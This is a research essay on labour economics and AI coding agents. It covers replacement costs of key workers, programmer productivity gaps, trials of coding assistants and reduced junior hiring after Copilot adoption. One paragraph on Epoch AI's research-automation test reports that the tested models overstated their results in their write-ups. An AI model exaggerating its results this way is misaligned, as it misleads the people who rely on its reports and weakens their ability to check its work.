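Colleagues in the same broad occupation group as the person who died gained an extra €224 in the first year, compared with €152 for other colleagues. Only those in the same group became more likely to stay at the firm, which makes sense if they could do some of that person's work.

When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations seem to have earned less afterwards, though most estimates are imprecise. The clearest result is in the 2022 version, where the death of someone in a highly specialised occupation raised pay by €322 for colleagues in the same group and lowered it by €364 for the others. For example, a firm that loses its best machine designer needs its other designers more, but it may have less for its sales staff to sell.

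A raise for colleagues is therefore a poor measure of how much the firm lost. In the earlier bargaining example, two engineers each understood half of a system. If one died, the other's pay would fall from 1.67 to 1, because half of the system is worth little alone. If they had documented everything first, the firm would cope better with the death, but the survivor's pay would rise from 1.17 to 2.

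Workers should also be harder to replace in thin labour markets, where few people nearby do the same job. In the 2022 version, the death of a specialised worker raised the pay of colleagues in the same occupation group by €440 in thin markets and €111 in thick ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker in the 2024 version, where the raises across all workers were €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones, a gap well within the margin of error. There was also no strong evidence that thin markets mattered more for specialists. In the model, replacement costs are still about twice as high in thin markets, but the evidence for this is modest.

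High unemployment didn't make workers easier to replace either. If anything, colleagues' raises were larger where more people were looking for work. One explanation is that firms there had to sort through more unsuitable applicants.

The results for high earners also changed between versions. In the 2024 version, Jäger and colleagues found that coworkers in the same occupation group gained €512 if the person who died was in the top quarter of the firm's pay scale and €195 otherwise. In the 2022 version, the effects were larger for people outside the top quarter, so neither result is a strong basis for conclusions.

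### When inventors and scientists lose a partner

Inventors and scientists resemble software engineers more than most of the workers in the German study do. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study the deaths of 4,714 inventors aged 60 or under. It followed about 14,000 people who had shared a patent with one of these inventors and compared them with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died.

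Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The losses grew gradually, probably because inventions take years to finish and earlier joint projects were still producing results.

Most of the decline came from patents the pair could no longer produce together. The decline was larger for people who had collaborated a lot, and the evidence suggests partners had learned to work well together over several projects, rather than simply being a good match from the start. The loss was about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company. These inventors therefore mostly lost a working relationship, which did not depend on sharing an employer.

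Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the person who died lost nothing. They became slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because they got the promotion or budget that would have gone to their colleague. Jaravel and colleagues point out that an inventor can contribute a great deal to colleagues' work and still leave no lasting gap if the firm finds a replacement.

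For a given survivor, a partner's death did more harm the more that partner had earned, and it had no clear effect if the partner had been in a lower earnings group than the survivor. Similarly, a senior engineer's departure might harm a junior collaborator a great deal, while the senior might lose little if the junior left.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) looks at people much nearer the top of their field. Its sample is 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, and 5,267 pairings of these scientists with their co-authors. The control group was similar researchers who had worked with eminent scientists who were still alive.

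After a star's death, co-authors' output, weighted by the quality of the journals they published in, fell by 5% to 8%. The drop became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery. Output fell no more among co-authors at the star's institution than among those elsewhere, but it fell by about 12% among those who worked on the most similar topics. The drop was also larger if other scientists had cited the star heavily, but not if the star had unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, likewise found that after such a death, high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators whose work was intellectually close to the dead scientist's.

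Each collaborator's output fell less after an eminent scientist died than after an inventor died, but the scientists had far more collaborators. Each dead inventor left about three co-inventors in the study, so a 15% loss each adds up to less than half of one person's output. Each eminent scientist left about 47 co-authors, so a loss of 5% to 8% each adds up to the output of between two and four people. The comparison is rough because patents and journal articles are different kinds of output, but it fits the idea that a few people matter so much because their work reaches many others.

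However, other people may fill the gap. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in those fields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. An unusually large share of the additional articles became highly cited, and many of the people who wrote them were new to the field.

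Similarly, if a software firm's chief architect died, close colleagues might achieve less while engineers with different ideas finally got to try them. Looking only at the close colleagues would then exaggerate the firm's loss. But the firm can't count on the same recovery as a scientific field, because it has to find and hire its newcomers, while a field is open to anyone.

### Why open-source records are harder to interpret

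Open-source projects leave detailed records of who wrote which code and when each person stopped contributing. The low recovery rate that Nourry and colleagues found looks far worse than anything in the death studies, probably in part because some of those projects were already finished or failing. A fairer test would compare projects that lost their core developers with equally active projects that kept them. If activity fell by 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, only 20 percentage points of the decline would be due to the departures.

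Avelino and colleagues' method for estimating the truck factor counts the people who know the code, but it doesn't measure how long a newcomer would need to learn it. A firm's replacement cost depends largely on that time. If two projects each depend on a single developer, a competent stranger might take over one in a week and need a year for the other.

### Who gets a share of a windfall

Even a worker whose departure would cost the firm a lot of money may receive little of it. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, measured how much workers receive when a firm suddenly becomes more profitable. They used American tax records to follow firms that applied for their first patent between about 2001 and 2011. The median firm had 17 workers.

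Kline and colleagues compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected, among applications in the same technical area and year. The two groups had been doing equally well before the decision. Comparing all firms with patents to all firms without them would have been misleading, because successful firms differ from unsuccessful ones in many ways. Most patents are worth little, so the researchers also predicted each one's value from what was known when the firm applied.

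When the patent office allowed one of the most valuable fifth of applications, the firm's annual surplus (total pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) rose by about $12,400 per worker. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar and the rest went to owners, lenders and taxes.

Pay rose much more for people who had been at the firm when it applied and stayed there, by about $7,800 a year, or 11%. For each extra dollar of surplus per worker, the average stayer gained about 61 cents, or 48 cents if we leave out anyone who had ever been named on a patent application, so the gains weren't limited to inventors. They went mainly to men, company officers and people in the top half of the pay scale.

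Starting pay for new hires didn't change noticeably. If the firm had been short of labour, or if every worker bargained for a share of profits on arrival, new hires should have gained too. People who left the firm also gained little, so other employers had probably not learned from the patent that its staff were unusually talented. The best explanation is that the firm now had more to lose if experienced people left. Staff did become more likely to stay, especially in the better-paid groups that got the largest raises.

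Jäger and colleagues adapted their model from this study. In both versions, existing staff earn more than new hires by

[η/(1 + η)] × C

where C is the cost of replacing one more worker. The number η (eta) is higher when paying existing staff more makes a bigger difference to whether they stay. Kline and colleagues estimate that C is about a year of a new hire's pay and that existing staff receive 73% of it. If new hires earn $60,000, existing staff would earn about $44,000 more. In the German study η is only 0.3 to 0.4, which implies that existing staff receive between 23% and 29% of their replacement cost.

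Both studies find that replacement costs are large, but they differ on how much of those costs workers can capture. The German firms were mostly ordinary businesses, while the American ones were small innovators whose secrets may have made experienced staff especially valuable. The American estimate is also imprecise. Still, even in firms that had just won a valuable patent, the people who stayed got an average raise of 11%, so their power to set their own pay was limited.

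### What averages hide

These studies identify the effect of losing a person, or of a windfall, much more convincingly than a simple comparison of firms could. But they mostly report averages, and the claim about AI concerns a few exceptional people. If the average cost of replacing a worker is 65% of a year's salary, it could be that every worker costs 65% to replace. It could also be that 99 workers in 100 cost 45% and the last one costs about 20 years' salary, in which case the firm does depend on one person but the average would not show it.

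The data also exclude many of the people who matter most here. The German records don't show pay above the limit for social security contributions, which was €66,000 in West Germany in 2011. The German study includes only firms that remained in the data throughout, so it might miss the small firms with the most to lose, which could close when a key person dies. It leaves out large firms because one death has too small an effect on their average pay to detect. Azoulay and colleagues did study exceptional people, but their 112 scientists worked in medicine and biology, where an individual's influence may differ from that of a lead engineer at a software company.

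All of the data on workers and firms predate coding agents. The German records end in 2011 and the inventors' records in 2012. Agents could raise or lower replacement costs, and we can't tell from the older results which effect is larger.

### What a study of firms with agents would measure

A new study could compare the effects of an engineer's death at software firms that already used coding agents with the effects at similar firms that had not yet adopted them. Each firm would need a comparison firm with the same use of agents but no death. If, for example, a death reduced the number of features released in the following year by 10% at firms without agents and by 4% at firms with them, this would suggest that agents had made engineers easier to replace. A 15% loss at firms with agents would suggest the opposite.

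Firms that adopt agents early may also have better documentation or more money, which would make a worker's death less disruptive. Researchers could partly account for this by looking at deaths in the same firms before they adopted agents. If those firms also lost only 4% then, the agents would not explain the small loss.

The study should measure output and revenue directly, which Jäger and colleagues couldn't do. It could record how long faults in the dead engineer's part of the code took to fix, how much the firm paid for a replacement, and when that person could first make changes without help. It should also follow the pay of colleagues who did different work, since a fall in their pay may be a sign that the firm has lost someone it badly needed.

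To test whether value had become concentrated, researchers would need to rank engineers before any of them died. Counts of submitted files would no longer show who understands the code, so a better ranking might use how many design decisions went through each engineer, or how often colleagues needed their approval for a change. If agents concentrate value, the loss from a death should grow for the highest-ranked engineers and shrink for most others, even if the average loss hardly changes.

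Researchers would struggle to find enough deaths. Only about 1.2% of the small German firms had a death in any given later year, so 1,000 software firms of that size would have about a dozen deaths a year, and probably fewer because programmers tend to be young. Very few of those who died would be their firm's most important engineer. Researchers could add other sudden absences, such as serious accidents, but would have to allow for people who continued to answer questions from home.

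Windfalls to firms are more common than worker deaths and would show directly which workers get the money. Researchers could repeat the patent study with firms that use AI agents and compare the raises of existing engineers with those of new hires. If agents let a newcomer take over a complex system within weeks, long-serving engineers should lose most of their advantage, so a valuable patent should raise their pay only slightly more than a newcomer's.

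## Whether coding tools narrow or widen gaps between programmers

A few engineers can hold most of a firm's value only if they are much better than their colleagues and AI does not help the colleagues catch up. Measurements from before AI show a smaller gap between programmers than many people in software assume when they talk of the "10x programmer", who supposedly does the work of ten ordinary ones.

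### The "10x programmer"

The belief goes back to an experiment on a different subject. In the 1960s, programmers could either work directly at a terminal or hand in a program and wait for results. Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared the two methods in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). They asked 12 experienced programmers to write and debug two programs, one that solved equations and one that found the way through a maze. Debugging was faster at the terminal, but the differences between people were more striking. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the equation program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1.

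Sackman and colleagues were concerned more with bad programmers than with good ones. They pointed out that one poor performer could use as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and thought a reliable test to weed out poor performers could save firms a great deal of money.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that the famous 28:1 ratio between programmers compared people at the terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. It fell to 9.5 to 1 without those who had written in assembly language, in which the programmer spells out every small step for the processor.

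The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest also tends to grow with the number of people tested, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody extremely slow. Prechelt therefore collected results from 61 tasks and compared typical members of the slowest and fastest quarters. The slower programmers usually took two to three times as long. Most of the programmers were computer science students, though, and professionals with more varied backgrounds may differ more.

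In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (2023), Jørgensen analysed 630 developers, mostly professionals, who had worked on sets of identical tasks. A developer who outperformed 90% of the others was about four times as productive as one who outperformed only 10%. If everyone had worked the same hours, the top fifth would have produced about 40% of the output. The gaps tended to be larger on harder tasks but were no larger among people with long experience.

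Some of this variation comes from good and bad days. Jørgensen found that only about 64% of it reflected lasting differences between people, after allowing for how hard each task was. Someone who finishes one task twice as fast as the typical programmer should therefore finish the next about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.64). A firm that judges its engineers by one spectacular project will overrate some of them. Most of Jørgensen's data came from Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute, whose own analysis (2020) challenged the idea that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others.

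The best evidence for exceptional programmers comes from a 2012 study by Bryan, cited by Jørgensen. Bryan examined 12 years of company records on nearly 200 programmers working on the same application. The top quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the top programmer alone completed 8.3%, about 16 times the average. But not everyone worked on the application full time, so some of the difference reflects hours rather than speed. On the other hand, task counts don't capture exceptional judgment, such as noticing that a task isn't worth doing or choosing a design that saves colleagues months of work.

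Most studies of AI tools measure percentage gains, which can make a gap look narrower than it is. Suppose one programmer finishes eight features a month and another finishes four. If an agent raises the first programmer's output by 50% and the second's by 75%, they finish twelve and seven. The ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.7, but the difference has grown from four features to five. In a market where all the customers choose the best product, the difference matters more than the ratio.

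### Trials of coding assistants

Early experiments with coding assistants suggested that AI narrows gaps between programmers. In field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that an assistant raised output by 26% on average. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, note that the gains were larger for people who had joined their company recently. They cite a similar result for customer-support staff, whose productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices. This may be because an assistant often suggests things an experienced person already knows. The pattern fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI which only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable people most.

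METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 and got a very different result (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the developers believed it had made them faster. Because all the developers were experienced, the trial couldn't show whether juniors would have done better with the same tools.

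METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then the tools had improved, and many of the developers were using agents.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

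Both later estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR also thinks they understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

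A trial can miss the whole effect of AI if a developer leaves out a single task. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, AI appears to save nothing.

This problem is even worse when measuring the gap between programmers, because a trial can't detect a small group pulling ahead if the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an analyst writing as TFD (2026) looked for such people in the data from the second trial and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 25% for the developer who gained most. No one who took part, then, seems to have pulled far ahead of the others.

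Records of how people use agents suggest much larger gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do tasks that METR staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates were based on 5,305 records of work by seven technical staff in January 2026. They ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with Claude Code, depending on the member of staff.

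The research group Epoch AI warns that estimates of this kind exaggerate productivity gains, because people wouldn't have written some of the code by hand. These figures therefore don't mean that one colleague became nine times as valuable as another. Suppose a researcher spends one hour with an agent making an interactive chart that would have taken 13 hours by hand. If the chart is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the agent has doubled the value of that hour, not multiplied it by 13. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

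### Who gained from agents at Microsoft

Coding agents spread quickly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic Much?* that by February 2026 developers were using them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 sampled projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because so few people are willing to give up AI for an experiment, researchers increasingly study how output changes when people start using it.

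Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have gone into the product. Based on a comparison with colleagues who used neither tool, they estimated that engineers who used an agent in early January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have (plausible range 15% to 34%). This was on top of any gain from the coding assistants these engineers already had.

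To compare career stages, Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked at the same engineers in weeks with and without an agent. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more in weeks when they used one on three days. Junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than that. Newcomers and the longest-serving staff also gained more than people who had been there for 5 to 15 years. Some of the newcomers' gain probably came from settling into the job. People may also have used agents most in weeks when their tasks were easy, so these percentages don't prove that the agents caused the gains.

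A large percentage gain for managers may also amount to little extra code. A manager who goes from two pull requests a month to three gains 50%, while an engineer who goes from ten to twelve gains 20% but adds twice as many pull requests.

Pull request counts may miss what senior developers gain. One senior developer described giving the agent a task and reviewing other people's changes and designs while it worked. That helps colleagues finish their work but doesn't add to the senior developer's count. Another developer thought the agents suited senior developers best because seniors can divide work into small pieces and judge the results, whereas juniors "don't know what they don't know". The counts don't support this view, since juniors gained more than mid-level engineers, but these numbers don't measure code quality.

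The gap between groups also depends on who uses the tools. The odds of trying Copilot CLI were about 13% lower for junior engineers than for mid-level ones, and about 22% higher for senior engineers who weren't managers. If 40% of juniors used an agent and gained 30%, while 60% of seniors used one and gained 20%, output would rise by 12% in both groups and the ratio between them would stay the same. Within each group, however, users' output would rise relative to that of non-users.

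Whether engineers tried Copilot CLI was linked much more closely to their colleagues' use of it than to their rank. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it than where nobody had. This may be because similar people work near each other, but if habits do spread between colleagues, some of the early gaps between engineers will close as their teams catch up.

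### Why the results for seniors disagree

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 papers on coding assistants, found that juniors tended to gain more but that there was no consensus on seniors. Two papers reported smaller gains for seniors, and METR's first trial found no significant benefit for them. One paper suggested that only experienced developers gained, and another suggested that experienced developers' productivity fell.

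The papers are hard to compare because together they used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical paper used only about five. Studies that asked for developers' opinions tended to report more positive results than studies that measured developers' work. Only six papers discussed experience as a possible influence on the results.

Differences in tasks could explain some of the disagreement. In three of the papers, gains from AI were smaller on harder tasks. If seniors get the hardest tasks, they will appear to gain less even if AI would help a junior and a senior equally on the same task. In that case, the difference between juniors' and seniors' gains should shrink as agents get better at hard tasks.

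Experienced developers may also give agents different work than other developers do. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 pull requests from agents on open-source projects, using data up to August 2025. They classed about a fifth of the developers as core, based on how many of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed. Core developers used agents mostly for documentation and tests. The others used agents about equally for documentation, tests, new features and bug fixes.

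This may mean that core developers kept for themselves the work where their knowledge of the project mattered most. If so, agents gave them more time for their bottleneck tasks, as Gans and Goldfarb's model suggests. But agents have improved greatly since August 2025, and core developers may now delegate more.

Both groups accepted about three quarters of the agents' changes without editing them, but peripheral developers were more likely to accept a change without running any automatic checks. Counting accepted changes could therefore overstate how far the less experienced developers had caught up, because unchecked code would count the same as checked code.

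### Working in unfamiliar programming languages

Agents can also close gaps between specialists. A skilled Python programmer usually needs months of practice to write good code in another language, such as Rust. Quispe and Xu studied whether agents let people work in languages they hadn't learned. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months and dated each person's adoption of Claude Code by the first piece of work that listed it as a co-author.

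Before adoption, the average developer worked in 0.9 languages a month, including months with no code. In the month of adoption, that number rose by 2.5, and the number of languages the developer had never used before rose by 1.2. Developers who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who already knew many.

The agents may not have caused all of this. Someone who has just decided to write a program in Rust has a good reason to install Claude Code that same month. About two thirds of the rise in languages remained after Quispe and Xu excluded work that listed Claude as a co-author. Many developers therefore seem to have changed their own work at the same time.

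If agents do have this effect, they make some engineers easier to replace. A firm whose only Rust programmer leaves could ask a Python programmer to take over with an agent's help, instead of searching for another Rust specialist. The replacement would still have to describe what the code should do and judge whether it works. In Quispe and Xu's model, an agent's output is worth nothing to someone who can't do this.

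How much a programmer gains from a coding agent may depend less on seniority than on how much of the task is new to them. A senior engineer may gain little in a familiar language and a lot in an unfamiliar one. This could explain some of the conflicting results.

### Equal results, unequal understanding

People can produce equally good code without understanding it equally well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

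Among students who used the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming quiz built better games. Students who used the agent built good games whatever their quiz score. But when the students later answered questions about their own code without looking at it, agent users did much worse than chatbot users. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores still understood their code better.

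The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better on average, because they started from more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Students who pasted instructions straight into the agent, or accepted its edits automatically, tended to understand less. They may have understood less to begin with, but if these habits were the cause, an engineer who avoided them could use an agent and still learn how the code works.

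The participants were students doing a task that took less than an hour, and their agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model far behind today's. At work they could also have asked the agent to add the new features. Understanding the code matters more when an agent fails, or when somebody has to decide whether its work is safe to use. As agents fail less often, fewer engineers may need to understand the code, but after a serious failure a firm would depend heavily on those who still understand it.

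Coding tools also make finished work less useful for judging programmers. If an employer gives job applicants a short coding task and lets them use an agent, a weak applicant may do as well as a strong one. Employers might then rely more on an applicant's track record, which favours people who already have one.

### Whether judgement stays human

Many engineers expect judgement to keep its value after agents take over the coding. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested one kind of judgement in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts each designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so the test compared their choices, not their programming.

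Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it needed about 43% as much to make the same progress. This is a demanding comparison, because the best attempts could come from different experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a lead of 2.3 times takes less than four months to build, so models would have overtaken the experts' best attempts only around the middle of 2026.

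Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Researchers had recently invented a better way to train AI models, and Epoch AI asked two models that hadn't seen it to devise a method as good. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

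The two tests used different models and different tasks, so we can't tell from them exactly where human judgement still has an advantage. AI may now choose well between experiments once somebody has set a clear goal, but still struggle to invent a new approach. If so, researchers whose main strength is choosing the next experiment will lose their advantage first, since any firm can rent a model that does it. People who invent new methods would keep theirs for longer, and one good method can improve every model a company trains.

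The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. A firm that relied on such reports could spend a lot of money on a method that doesn't work, so researchers who can spot the exaggeration are valuable too. But spotting a bad result is probably a more common skill than inventing a good method, and so less likely to make one person irreplaceable.

Neither test shows much about judgement in ordinary software. An AI research experiment can give a clear result within hours or days. A team that redesigns a hospital's billing system may not know for a year whether it chose well, and even then may not know which decision made the difference. AI developers will find it harder to train and test models on such decisions. But the same delay and uncertainty make it difficult for a firm to tell which of its engineers have good judgement, so it may pay for confidence or a lucky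 record instead.

### Why novices' gains may not create work for novices

Even if juniors gain more from AI than seniors, firms may not want more of them. Trials measure how much a tool helps a person who is already doing the task, not whether the firm still needs that person once it has the tool.

In Gans's model, an agent can move a junior's task into a senior's job, even when the junior gains more from the agent than the senior does. Suppose a senior who costs $100 an hour could do a task alone in seven hours, for $700. If a junior who costs $50 an hour spends eight hours on it instead, and the senior spends two hours explaining the task and checking the result, the total is $600, so the firm uses the junior.

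Now an agent can do most of the work for $20. With its help, the junior needs only one hour, and the firm's total cost falls to $270. A trial would show the junior working eight times as fast. But the senior could give the same explanation to the agent and check its result in the same two hours, for a total of $220. The senior's time on the task has fallen from seven hours to two, a smaller gain than the junior's. Yet the firm now has no reason to involve the junior unless the junior's hour saves the senior more than half an hour of explaining and checking, or the firm wants to train a future senior.

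A shortage of seniors can limit how many juniors a firm employs, even when juniors remain useful. Suppose each junior completes four changes a week and a senior needs two hours to check each change. A senior who checks changes for 40 hours a week can support five juniors, who produce 20 changes. If agents raise each junior's output by 50%, to six changes a week, the senior can still check only 20. Three juniors can now produce 18, and a fourth would be idle for most of the week. The firm therefore needs fewer juniors as they become faster, unless it can also speed up the checking or hire another senior.

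## Whom firms hire after adopting AI

Large firms that adopted a coding assistant went on to hire fewer juniors, as one would expect if their seniors had no more time to check code. They did not hire more seniors. The best evidence is *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, in which Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 companies after GitHub began selling its assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. These companies employed 45 million people, including 38% of American programmers. The average company was 47 years old and had about 8,300 employees, 823 of them in technical work such as building, testing or securing software.

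### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Simply comparing firms that had Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers were larger, had more technical staff and had been hiring faster. Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to buy Copilot sooner than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and they found it in the way large companies buy software. Programmers at these companies usually can't install a new tool themselves, because lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve it first, and bringing them all together takes a lot of effort.

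All 5,414 firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, under contracts that set regular dates for reviewing the service. Firms could consider Copilot much more easily at a review because the relevant staff were already meeting GitHub's salespeople. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates scheduled as of December 2022, the month before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot eight months earlier than a firm with a review in October, though neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

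They then compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. Because firms were reviewed at different times, those still waiting could be used to estimate what would have happened without a review, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot. Before the review, about 4% of the remaining firms bought Copilot each month. This rate did not rise as the date approached, but purchases jumped in the month of the review.

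The method would fail if reviews affected hiring in some other way, for example because firms set their budgets at the same time. Raymond and Dillon therefore checked reviews from before Copilot existed and found no effect on technical hiring. They also found no fall in accountant hiring after the 2023 reviews, so a company-wide hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the year, but controlling for size and industry barely changed the results. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

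### How 7.6% becomes 29%

Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers than firms still waiting for one. But most of the reviewed firms either would have had Copilot by then anyway or still didn't have it. If reviews affect hiring only by prompting firms to buy Copilot, the whole difference must come from the minority that bought it because of the review.

Suppose 100 firms would each have hired 100 programmers. After their reviews they hire 9,240 in total instead of 10,000, and 19 of them have Copilot only because of the review. Those 19 firms must account for all 760 missing hires, or 40 each, so their hiring has fallen by 40%. Raymond and Dillon do the same division with logarithms, which suit percentage changes better:

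−0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41

The estimated fall in hiring of technical workers is 34% using monthly figures and 29% using quarterly figures. With a 29% fall, a firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would hire 39.

The 29% is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so it includes no effect. The 7.6% is more reliable, though it could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14%. The estimate also applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier. Copilot may have affected hiring differently at the most enthusiastic firms, which didn't need that help.

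Firms did not noticeably lose or dismiss more technical staff, as the estimated 2.9% rise in departures was well within the margin of error. Total technical headcount didn't change detectably either, because a year's hiring is small compared with the existing workforce. The average firm hired about 18 technical workers a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical staff.

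The number of technical job advertisements fell by 14% a year after the review, but each one stayed open for about as long as before. This suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them. If AI made firms compete for scarce talent, their vacancies would probably take longer to fill.

### Fewer juniors, but no rush for seniors

Raymond and Dillon took their hiring data from Revelio Labs, which compiles public career profiles, mainly from LinkedIn. They counted the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior and the rest as experienced. The junior group includes interns and trainees, but its software engineers had finished their first degree 4.8 years earlier on average, compared with 8.7 years for experienced engineers, so many of them were not new graduates.

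An AI model estimated how much coding each role involved by reading job descriptions from before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47% of the described work for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality assurance engineers. The other four technical roles ranged from 19% for infrastructure engineers to 5% for design engineers, most of whom worked on physical products.

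Hiring fell in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted the decline on its own. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four, though most were imprecise. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that bought Copilot because of the reviews. Before the launch, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates imply that Copilot reduced this share to 52%. The statistical evidence that Copilot shifted junior hiring away from coding is much stronger than the evidence that it cut technical hiring by 29%.

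Raymond and Dillon explain this by arguing that coding is easier to separate from a junior's job than from a senior's, which is similar to the theory of weak and strong bundles. Junior jobs also involve somewhat more coding than senior ones in the same role, but the gap remained when they measured coding separately for each level.

They use a simple formula to show why hiring can change so differently within one firm. The number of workers a firm needs from a particular group is

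L = m × T / a

where T is the number of software tasks the firm takes on, m is the share of them that the group does, and a is the number of tasks each member completes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month. Juniors do 40% of them at a rate of 20 each, so the firm needs 20 juniors. Seniors do the other 60% at a rate of 10 each, because their tasks are harder, so it needs 60 seniors.

With an assistant, the firm takes on 1,100 tasks. Each junior now completes 26 and each senior 12.5, but seniors also take over some of the juniors' work, which raises their share of the tasks to 70%. The firm then needs about 13 juniors and 62 seniors. The number of seniors barely changes, even though each one completes more tasks.

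Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the number of experienced software engineers hired. Their best estimate was a fall of about 15%, but it is uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. Demand for senior engineers therefore appears to have held steady while demand for juniors dropped. Demand for seniors did not surge, which it should have done if firms had responded to AI by competing for experienced people.

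Firms became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the average new hire was 1.3 years further past their first degree than would otherwise have been the case, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. A general surplus of experienced applicants can't easily explain this, because firms still waiting for a review were recruiting in the same market.

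The average experience of new hires can rise even if firms don't hire a larger number of highly experienced people. Suppose a firm used to hire eight engineers with ten years' experience and two with three years'. The average was 8.6 years. If the firm stops hiring the two less experienced engineers, the average rises to ten years, though it still hires only eight highly experienced ones.

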